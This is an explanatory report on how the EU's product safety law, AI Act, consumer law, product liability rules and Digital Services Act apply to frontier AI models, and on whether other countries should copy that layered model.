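# The EU's product safety, consumer and platform rules as a template for governing frontier AI in other countries

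## What the EU model is and what copying it would mean

The European Union (EU) governs advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through a layered model, in which product safety rules, including the AI Act of 2024, apply alongside consumer and liability law and the rules for large online platforms. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether other countries can or should copy this model, above all for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

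The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems (quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* page). This covers a language model that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, but not a program that only reads number plates. The definition excludes models that a developer uses solely for research, development or prototyping before supplying them to anyone. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says the Act has rules for general-purpose models because one model can form the basis of many products. A fault in the model can then appear in all of those products.

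The harms differ greatly in scale. Ordinary consumer harm happens when a subscriber pays for a service that does less than the seller promised, or loses money by following a chatbot's faulty advice. Societal harm comes through services with tens of millions of users, for instance when they spread illegal content. On large-scale harm, the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which carries one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, deliberate misuse, and problems keeping a model under control and in line with human intent. The longer extract in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* adds offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves.

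"Systemic risk" has two meanings in EU law. In the AI Act, it means large-scale risk from the most capable models, and this risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. In the Digital Services Act, the EU's main platform law, it means societal risk from very large online services. A model could pose a systemic risk under the AI Act with only a handful of users.

### Three layers on one product

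Suppose a company in California trains a frontier model, sells chatbot subscriptions in Europe and lets the chatbot search the web. All the layers of EU rules may apply to it, each for a different reason.

Product safety law concerns the thing a company supplies. Most EU product laws share a method called the New Legislative Framework. Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) explains it using children's toys and lifts. The law sets essential requirements in general terms, and technical standards fill in the detail. A maker who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested from Europe's standards bodies, is presumed to comply. Before sale, the maker or an outside body carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the requirements. The maker then puts the letters "CE" on the product and may sell it in all 27 member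 states, where national market surveillance authorities monitor it. Most of the duties depend on "placing on the market", which means the first supply of the product in the EU.

The AI Act applies this method to AI systems with a high-risk purpose, bans a short list of practices and leaves most other systems with few duties. Sorting by purpose works poorly for models with so many uses. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, midway through the drafting, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models. Kaminski and Selbst regard these rules as a departure from the product safety framework. The rules require documentation from every provider (the Act's word for a developer) and risk testing from providers of models with systemic risk. Providers may show compliance by signing and following the 2025 Code of Practice. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers.

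The Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for most other breaches at €15 million or 3%, according to the text of Article 99 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the same limit of €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission itself fines.

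Consumer and liability law governs what a company promises as a trader, which terms it puts in its contracts, and who pays when its product injures someone. Most of this law long predates chatbots. Recital 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) preserves it, so consumers keep all their existing rights and remedies, including compensation for damage from defective products. Kaminski and Selbst point out that the AI Act contains no individual right of redress, so a person who wants money for an injury has to find the claim in some other law. Much of consumer and liability law also takes the form of directives, which instruct member states to pass laws of their own, whereas the AI Act and the Digital Services Act are regulations, which bind companies directly.

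Platform law concerns the running service. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers intermediary services, which carry, store or help people find content that others have made. Its aims, set out in Article 1 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), are a working internal market, a safe online environment and consumer protection. The strictest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates because they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. Their operators must assess and reduce the risks that the service creates and undergo audits. The Californian company could come under these duties through its search function, if enough Europeans use it.

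In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly to settle who supervises a company when the layers overlap. With some exceptions, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office sole charge of an AI system when the same corporate group built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Commission also supervises AI that is itself a very large platform or search engine, or is part of one. Examination of such AI starts from the risk assessment and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires of the company.

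| Layer | Legal object | When it applies | Main enforcers | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety law, including the AI Act | The product: an AI system or a general-purpose AI model | From placing on the market, with checks before and monitoring after | National market surveillance authorities for most AI systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models and for most systems that the same group builds on them | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices and up to 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; withdrawal or recall of a system |
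| Consumer and liability law | The trader and its dealings with consumers; for liability, the maker of a defective product | At the offer, the sale and during the contract; for liability, once damage has occurred | National courts and consumer authorities | Compensation; penalties under national law |
| Platform law (the Digital Services Act) | The online service | While the service operates; the strictest duties follow designation | The Commission for the special duties of very large services; national authorities for most others | Fines |

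### Why the EU used its market powers

The EU modelled its AI rules on product safety law for goods such as toys and lifts, partly for constitutional reasons. It is not a sovereign state, and under the principle of conferral it may legislate only where its member states have given it power by treaty. They keep all other powers, which Kaminski and Selbst say include internal security and crime prevention. But they have given the EU broad power over the single market.

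That power is in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The text, which the German occupational safety and standards commission KAN publishes as *Approximation of Laws*, allows the Parliament and the Council to bring national laws closer together to establish the internal market or make it work, except on tax, the free movement of persons and the rights of employees. To use Article 114 for AI, the legislators therefore had to present AI as a market problem. In recital 3 of the AI Act, they reasoned that AI systems circulate easily across borders, that some member states were already considering national rules, and that diverging rules would split the market and leave companies unsure of the law. They therefore set uniform duties for the whole EU. They relied on a different article, which concerns personal data, only for a few rules on police use of AI, such as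 those on remote biometric identification. The Digital Services Act also rests on Article 114.

Article 114 pushed the EU towards market regulation, but this can take many forms, so the article does not fully explain the choice of product safety. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, observes that the Digital Services Act follows the pattern of consumer protection and that another EU law of the same period aims at competition between large technology companies. The Commission's own expert group on AI had recommended an approach based on principles and rights. According to Almada, the Commission chose product safety because the EU and its member states had institutions with decades of experience in it, because the method was already well regarded abroad, and because it would help create a single market for AI.

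The AI Act takes its form partly because the EU needed a market justification for it and partly by choice, and a country considering copying it should know which features were chosen. Kaminski and Selbst add that the constraint has loosened because so many subjects now count as internal market matters. They compare this with the growth of federal power in the United States under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. A national parliament with general lawmaking powers needs no market justification. It could impose duties directly on the developer as a company, whatever model that company trains or sells, which scholars call entity-based regulation. Product law may still be the better choice for such a country, but the EU's reasons for choosing it do not necessarily apply there.

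### What counts as copying

A legal transplant occurs when one legal system adopts a rule, or a whole law, from another. It is the most direct kind of policy diffusion, which is the spread of policies between governments, whether through treaties, trade agreements, imitation or commercial pressure.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for one way EU rules spread to other countries, through the size of the European market. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules worldwide because that costs them less than making a separate product for Europe or leaving the European market. It becomes de jure when other states pass similar laws, often, in Bradford's account, after companies that already comply have lobbied for them. Bradford says the effect depends on conditions such as strict rules and a product that companies cannot easily split by region.

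The AI Act also binds foreign companies that supply the EU market, which is easy to confuse with the Brussels effect. A Californian company must follow EU law for its European product. The de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company also gives its users in Brazil or Japan the same safeguards when no local law requires them.

Copying also comes in degrees. A country can adopt the text of an EU law, or it can borrow only the method (risk tiers, technical standards, checks after sale) and write its own text. Almada considers this looser kind of influence possible even where no provision is copied. He also writes that a government without much technical expertise may stay close to the EU's rules to benefit from the work of EU regulators, a motive that has little to do with market pressure.

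Copying the text of the AI Act would not supply the institutions it depends on. The original Act runs to 144 pages in English, with 113 articles and 13 annexes, and its rules presuppose standards bodies, testing organisations and market surveillance authorities. Even the EU has struggled to get these ready. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies for governance and conformity assessment were late, which increased the burden on companies. A country that adopted only the AI Act would also lack the other laws Europeans rely on for compensation. That would matter little if its own courts and consumer laws already provided compensation, but otherwise it would have rules for developers and little to offer people injured by their products.

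### Spread, fit and merit

Writers on the subject often conflate three questions. The first is whether EU rules will spread, which calls for a prediction about markets, lobbying and diplomacy. The second is whether the rules can work elsewhere, which depends on a country's constitution, regulators and existing laws. The third is whether a country should copy them for frontier AI, which calls for a judgement about which harms matter most and what the alternatives are.

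Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Companies might adopt the wrong EU rules worldwide to save money, and a powerful trading partner's objections might stop a well-designed rule from spreading. The European Parliament and Council had the first question in mind from the start, and in recital 8 they tied the Act to the aim of being "a global leader" in trustworthy AI. Almada expects the Act to influence other jurisdictions, though perhaps less than the EU's data protection law has, but denies that it is a gold standard for them. He also reports an argument that the Act's spread could defeat the EU's own purpose, because the compromises behind it left gaps in the protection of fundamental rights and other countries would copy those gaps. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act "not well-designed to be exported", which is a reason to doubt that a transplant would work well,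 though other countries might still attempt one.

There are three main positions on whether the EU model is worth copying. Some hold that the layered model is a usable template because it is already written, partly tested, and built from kinds of law that many countries already have. Others consider it too European and too costly to copy. A third group objects that product rules miss the main risks of frontier AI, because most duties begin when a company supplies a model to others, while some of the gravest dangers may arise earlier, inside the company. Many in this group therefore prefer entity-based regulation.

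Part of this dispute is about values, but much of it depends on four questions of fact. Did earlier EU laws on products, data and platforms work in the countries that copied them? What have countries outside the EU enacted for AI, and how much of it is European in origin? Would the layers be valid under United States law, which governs many of the leading developers? And have EU authorities managed to apply the rules to frontier AI?

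## How EU product safety law and the AI Act reach a frontier model

EU product safety law developed around physical goods, and its method is easier to see in a toy than in software. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk AI systems but largely drops it for frontier models.

### From the toy factory to the recall

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a talking teddy bear for two-year-olds. The EU's toy safety directive, one of the laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, sets the essential requirements. These describe results and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, the bear must not choke, burn or poison a child, but the directive does not specify how firmly to attach its eyes.

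Harmonised standards supply that kind of detail. In the European toy standard's test for small parts, a tester pulls at the bear and drops any piece that comes off into a cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat. If the piece fits inside, the bear fails. The manufacturer may ignore the standard, but then it loses the presumption of compliance and has to show by other means that the bear is safe.

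The next step is the conformity assessment. The manufacturer analyses the hazards, runs the tests and puts the results in a technical file. If harmonised standards cover all the hazards and the manufacturer has followed them, it may do the whole assessment itself. Otherwise it must send a sample to a "notified body", usually a private testing organisation approved by a national authority. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the bear.

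The CE mark is the manufacturer's own claim. No public authority has looked at the bear by this stage, whereas an agency assesses a medicine before anyone may sell it. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, quoted by Kaminski and Selbst, explain that the framework assumes manufacturers know their own design and production best.

Once the bears are on sale, market surveillance authorities can take them from shops, test them and demand the technical file. If the eyes come off, the authorities can order the manufacturer to fix the fault, withdraw the bear from sale or recall the bears that families already own. A manufacturer that discovers the fault first must act without waiting for an order.

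All of this depends on everyone knowing what the product is for and on a tester being able to measure whether it is safe for that use. Both conditions are easy to overlook when the product is a teddy bear.

### The same steps for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems by their intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which existing EU laws require an outside assessment, as they may for a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its purpose under one of eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but software that uses the same techniques to rank holiday photographs is not.

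A provider may exempt a listed system by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider has to document this decision, but no authority checks it beforehand. Kaminski and Selbst call the exemption a potential loophole and suspect that some companies will add a person to the process for show. The provider of the applicant-ranking software could probably not use the exemption, since it excludes systems that profile people.

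That provider must therefore meet the essential requirements. It must run a risk management system that reduces risks to an "acceptable" level, and use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The software must keep logs automatically, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no numerical thresholds for "acceptable" or "appropriate", much as the toy directive doesn't specify how strong the stitching must be.

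A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is supposed to fill in the Act's details. Kaminski and Selbst expect companies to comply mainly by following the committee's standards. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard on the outside and soft within, because so much of its substance depends on documents that private organisations write. If the standards are inadequate, the Commission may issue its own specifications. The standards are late, and the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties.

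The conformity assessment covers the provider's quality management system, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the software after sale. Who carries it out depends on the purpose:

- For most of the Annex III list, including employment and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself if it has followed published standards. If not, it needs an outside assessor, which is the rule for the teddy bear.
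- For AI in a product that another safety law covers, the provider uses that law's procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it.

After the sale, the provider must keep its documentation for ten years and correct, withdraw or recall a system that no longer complies. The employer that uses the software, which the Act calls a "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the software, typically keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using it after a serious incident. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and the training data.

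The steps are the same as for the bear, but they work less well. A tester can drop a loose eye into a cylinder, whereas no comparable device measures how much unfair treatment of applicants is acceptable. European law does not normally treat any level of rights violation as tolerable. Kaminski and Selbst also point out that the Act requires outside assessment mainly where physical safety is at stake and leaves most threats to fundamental rights to self-assessment. Their criticism applies to the high-risk regime as a whole and is not specific to frontier models.

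### Why a model without one purpose did not fit

Sorting AI systems by purpose made sense for the AI of the 2010s. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that developers of traditional machine-learning models needed a new labelled data set and a new model for each task. Its example is a brain tumour detector that worked well on scans from one medical centre but much worse on similar scans from another. A regulator can ask which patients and scanners such a system is for and then test it on those.

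Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier depends on its purpose, its training data must be representative for that purpose, and testing must show that it performs consistently for that purpose. A frontier model can do tasks as different as drafting a dismissal letter and explaining a blood test, so neither its developer nor a regulator has a single purpose to start from when applying these rules.

The AI Act places some duties on the model's developer instead of leaving them all with the companies that build final products. Those companies know what their products are for, but they did not train the model and often cannot inspect it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should depend partly on control, and the developer controls the model's architecture, training data and built-in safeguards. Treating every general-purpose model as high-risk would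 have gone too far, because a poetry app would have faced the same requirements as hiring software.

The problem predated ChatGPT, which made it urgent. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Kaminski and Selbst cite a press release of 6 December 2022 from the Council, which represents the national governments, that mentions new provisions on general-purpose AI. The governments could not have drafted and agreed such provisions in six days, so they must have seen the gap earlier. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with separate rules for "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Gstrein and colleagues, general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects in the final negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The compromise dropped the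 term "foundation model" and kept a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The chapter has two levels, and the lower one applies to all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb from the Commission's guidelines, which is that a model is likely to qualify if training it took more than 10^23 floating point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, with numbers that may have decimals.

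The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for the provider:

- to keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
- to inform companies that want to build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limits;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of the mining of their works;
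- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose parameters and architecture are public, unless the model has systemic risk.

The second duty connects this chapter to the high-risk regime. Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking software builds it on a language model from the Californian company in the earlier example. The software maker is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to carry out the conformity assessment. For that it needs to know how the model behaves, and only the Californian company can tell it. Teichmann observes that this chain depends heavily on the quality of the model provider's documentation. If an employer skips the software maker and modifies a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the high-risk duties.

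The chatbot is a system, distinct from the model inside it. Kaminski and Selbst note that general-purpose systems do not fall into any risk tier by default, though a specific use can place them in one. Article 50 of the Act still requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content in a machine-readable form.

A developer that sells only a chatbot must still meet the duties for the underlying model. According to the European Commission's Q&A, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

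### The compute threshold, worked through

The chapter's upper level applies to what the AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as models advance and is hard to apply to a model still in training. The Act therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating point operations.

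Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text or other data the developer trains it on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

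Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, which its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the law presumes that the hypothetical model has high-impact capabilities. A model with about 111 billion parameters trained on the same data would reach the threshold.

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter to process each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active parameters count. If the invented model used 100 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, so further training with more than 10^24 operations would put the model over.

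The same arithmetic matters to companies that fine-tune someone else's model, or train it further for their own purposes. Teichmann calls the point at which such a company becomes the provider of a new model one of the Act's most significant grey areas, and wants guidance on it. Under an indicative test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the invented model with all its parameters active, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Most companies that adapt a frontier model will therefore not become providers of a general-purpose model, although they may still be providers of a high-risk system.

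Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer knows the figure in advance and an outsider can roughly check it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper hardware brings more developers above the threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Recital 111, in the copy that Mishcon de Reya publishes, calls for adjusting the threshold for both reasons and for adding benchmarks of capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Kaminski and Selbst report figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that, in May 2025, about 20 of the more than 300 models it had studied were above that threshold and one was above 10^26.

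The Act allows exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It does so using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*). The criteria also include the model's reach, and one marker of this is having 10,000 registered business users. The power to designate makes a fixed threshold less of a problem, provided the Commission hears about the model in time.

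According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test or of it becoming known that the model will do so. The developer of the invented model would know this from its training plan, so it might have to notify the Commission months before it had anything to sell. The manufacturer of the teddy bear has no comparable duty while it is still designing the bear. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months.

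### What the provider of such a model has to do

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, supply or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, since a thief who copies the parameters gets the model without its owner's controls.

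The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice turns the short text of Article 55 into a procedure. A signatory first writes a framework for how it will find, measure and limit systemic risks. For each model, it must consider at least these four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

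The signatory normally sends the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. In the report, the company describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except in cases such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Security measures must be able to stop at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The deadline for first reporting a serious incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

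The main difference between the Code and the toy standard is who sets the pass mark. An outside standards body decided the size of the small-parts cylinder, whereas a company that signs the Code defines and justifies its own acceptable level of risk, and the AI Office examines its reasoning. An outside limit would be hard to set at present, because scientists have no agreed measure of how much help to a would-be bomb maker is too much. But without one, two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach different conclusions and both be following the Code.

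Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that does not sign still has the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Kaminski and Selbst are wary of how the Code was drafted. More than a thousand people and organisations took part, but the model developers had privileged access to the latest text. Kaminski and Selbst also think that a provider could keep following a weak Code after a stricter harmonised standard appears. That reading is open to doubt, because Article 55 lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published".

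To enforce the chapter, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for corrective measures. It can make those measures binding after what the Act calls a structured dialogue. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine a provider merely for refusing a request for information.

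Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### How far this departs from product law

Kaminski and Selbst see the general-purpose chapter as departing from product safety law mainly in its institutions. In their account, the drafters imitated some concepts from the rest of the Act but attached them to different institutions and means of enforcement.

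| Step | Talking teddy bear | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Use in play by children | Intended purpose | Capabilities, with training compute as a proxy |
| Source of detailed rules | Harmonised standards | Harmonised standards, which are late | The Code of Practice, until a harmonised standard exists |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment by the maker or a notified body | Conformity assessment, in most cases by the provider | No conformity assessment; the provider notifies the Commission, evaluates the model and, if it has signed the Code, sends a report |
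| CE mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor | National authorities | National authorities in most cases | The Commission, through the AI Office |

The last column lacks the conformity assessment, which is the centre of the New Legislative Framework, as well as the notified bodies and national inspectors. Three elements of product law remain: the provider is the responsible party, placing the model on the market is the main trigger for its duties, and following a standard counts as compliance. Kaminski and Selbst find it almost comic that Articles 40 and 41 presume general-purpose models that follow the standards to be "in conformity", since the Act never requires a conformity assessment for such models.

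Gstrein and colleagues describe the AI Act as a hybrid whose provisions still mostly concern product safety, standards and consumer protection. But most of the Act's provisions concern high-risk systems, and the general-purpose chapter, which is aimed at frontier risk, is the part least typical of product law.

A country thinking of copying the Act therefore has two separate decisions to make, one about the product safety rules and one about the chapter on general-purpose models. Decades of experience with toys and lifts are weak evidence for or against the general-purpose chapter. The chapter also needs different institutions. A government could adopt it without a network of testing laboratories and local inspectors, but would need a central office whose staff can evaluate a frontier model and argue with its developers. Many governments already inspect toys, but few have an office like this.

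### Other product laws and stand-alone software

Older product laws also apply to some AI, but how much they cover depends on whether standalone software counts as a product.

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires businesses to sell only safe consumer products and covers risks that no more specific EU safety law addresses. It uses neither the CE mark nor the AI Act's risk tiers. Businesses and authorities assessing a product's safety must consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", so the AI inside a robot vacuum cleaner is clearly relevant. It is less clear whether the regulation covers an app sold on its own, such as a chatbot subscription, because its definition of a product refers to an "item" and does not mention software.

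The sectoral laws differ in how they cover software. The Medical Device Regulation names software expressly, so a program can be a medical device without any hardware. Whether it is one depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. A program marketed for detecting skin cancer in photographs is a medical device, while a general chatbot that answers questions about moles normally is not. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, treats software as a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act.

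Toy law is the narrowest of the three. The toy safety directive excludes computer games and similar entertainment software, so a storytelling app for children is not a toy. If a manufacturer puts the same software into a teddy bear, the whole bear has to meet the toy requirements. Those requirements mainly cover physical and chemical hazards, so they would do little about a bear that gives a child bad advice.

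## How consumer law, product liability and platform rules reach a chatbot

When a chatbot gives bad advice, the most useful EU rules are mostly in consumer law, liability law and the Digital Services Act, rather than in product safety law.

### What a company may promise and put in its contracts

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to businesses that deal with consumers in the EU. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a practice is generally unfair if it falls short of the care that consumers may reasonably expect from the trader and is likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A pending reform largely restates this test. Lying about a product is unfair if it affects what people buy, and so is leaving out information they need for an informed choice. A company would therefore risk breaking the directive if it advertised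 its chatbot as never wrong or kept quiet about its errors.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek because it considered that the company gave users too little warning of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek told users only that they were dealing with AI and that its replies were "for reference only", and neither notice was in Italian. DeepSeek answered that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

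Many people use chatbots for free, so Italy's competition authority, AGCM, had to establish that consumer law applied. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports that the authority treated the choice to use a chatbot as a "commercial decision" even when the user pays nothing.

AGCM closed the case in December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made commitments it had to carry out within 90 days. DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, to show another when they ask about legal, medical or financial matters, and to translate its terms and conditions. It also promised to reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to reputable sources while the model answers. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination”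 risks* (2026) describes similar promises of clearer warnings from the French developer Mistral and from NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots.

The Italian cases are good evidence that a national authority can apply old consumer law to a foreign AI developer, but weaker evidence that it can make a model safer. Most of the commitments concern warnings, which don't change the model's answers.

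A separate 1993 directive covers contract terms that the consumer had no chance to negotiate, as in nearly every chatbot subscription. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stands. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude a seller's liability for a customer's death or injury. If the Californian company from the earlier example had a clause making users accept all risks to their health, a French court could disregard it.

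Most consumer losses are too small for a lawsuit. If a company wrongly charges a million subscribers €20 each, it gains €20 million, but hardly any subscribers will hire a lawyer. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 therefore lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, ask a court to stop a practice or order compensation for a whole group. The directive covers breaches of the EU laws on its list, and legislators added the AI Act to that list in 2024. An association can use the directive to stop a breach of the AI Act, but the directive alone does not give consumers a right to compensation for one.

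On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), a business whose AI agent concludes contracts for consumers would have to let them decide which purchases need their confirmation, for instance by setting a maximum price.

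The proposed changes to enforcement would probably matter more to a large developer. At present, national authorities such as AGCM bring most cases. National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package* (2026) describes a companion proposal that would let the Commission itself investigate infringements affecting at least two-thirds of member states that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population, and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National courts would then have to treat the infringement as proven when consumers claimed compensation for it. The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to either proposal. According to Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act is unlikely to be in force before the end of 2028.

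### Who pays when a chatbot injures someone

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks the Californian company's chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot says yes, she takes them, and she spends a week in hospital with liver damage. She could sue for negligence under French law, but she would have to show that the company had been careless. Under product liability law, she would have to show only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her.

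The EU has had a product liability law since 1985, and many other countries have imitated it. The new version, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. That date is harder to determine for a chatbot that has been online for years and runs on a new model every few months than for a product like a kettle. The new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one for some purposes, but courts may have to decide when a change of model counts as a substantial modification.

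#### Software, but not information

The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, which settles an old dispute over whether software counts as one. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), mention AI systems by name, cover software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treat the developer as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its developer supplies it without a commercial purpose, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

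The same recital states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The Californian company could argue that its chatbot's answer is information too. The woman in Lyon would reply that the chatbot produced the answer itself, whereas a newspaper carries its author's words, so the fault is in the software. Her argument seems stronger, since the recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", but courts have yet to settle the point under the new directive.

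She could also choose whom to sue. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable as well. If she had used a health app built on the company's model, and a defect in the model had made the app defective, both the app's maker and the model's developer could be liable. She could then claim the whole sum from either, and the two companies would have to divide the cost.

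#### Defect and proof

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable uses, any ability it has to keep learning after sale, and the relevant safety rules. A company might point to a banner like the one DeepSeek promised in Italy and argue that nobody was entitled to expect correct answers. The woman could respond that people foreseeably ask chatbots about medicines even when there is a banner. A warning required under consumer law could become part of the developer's defence in a liability case.

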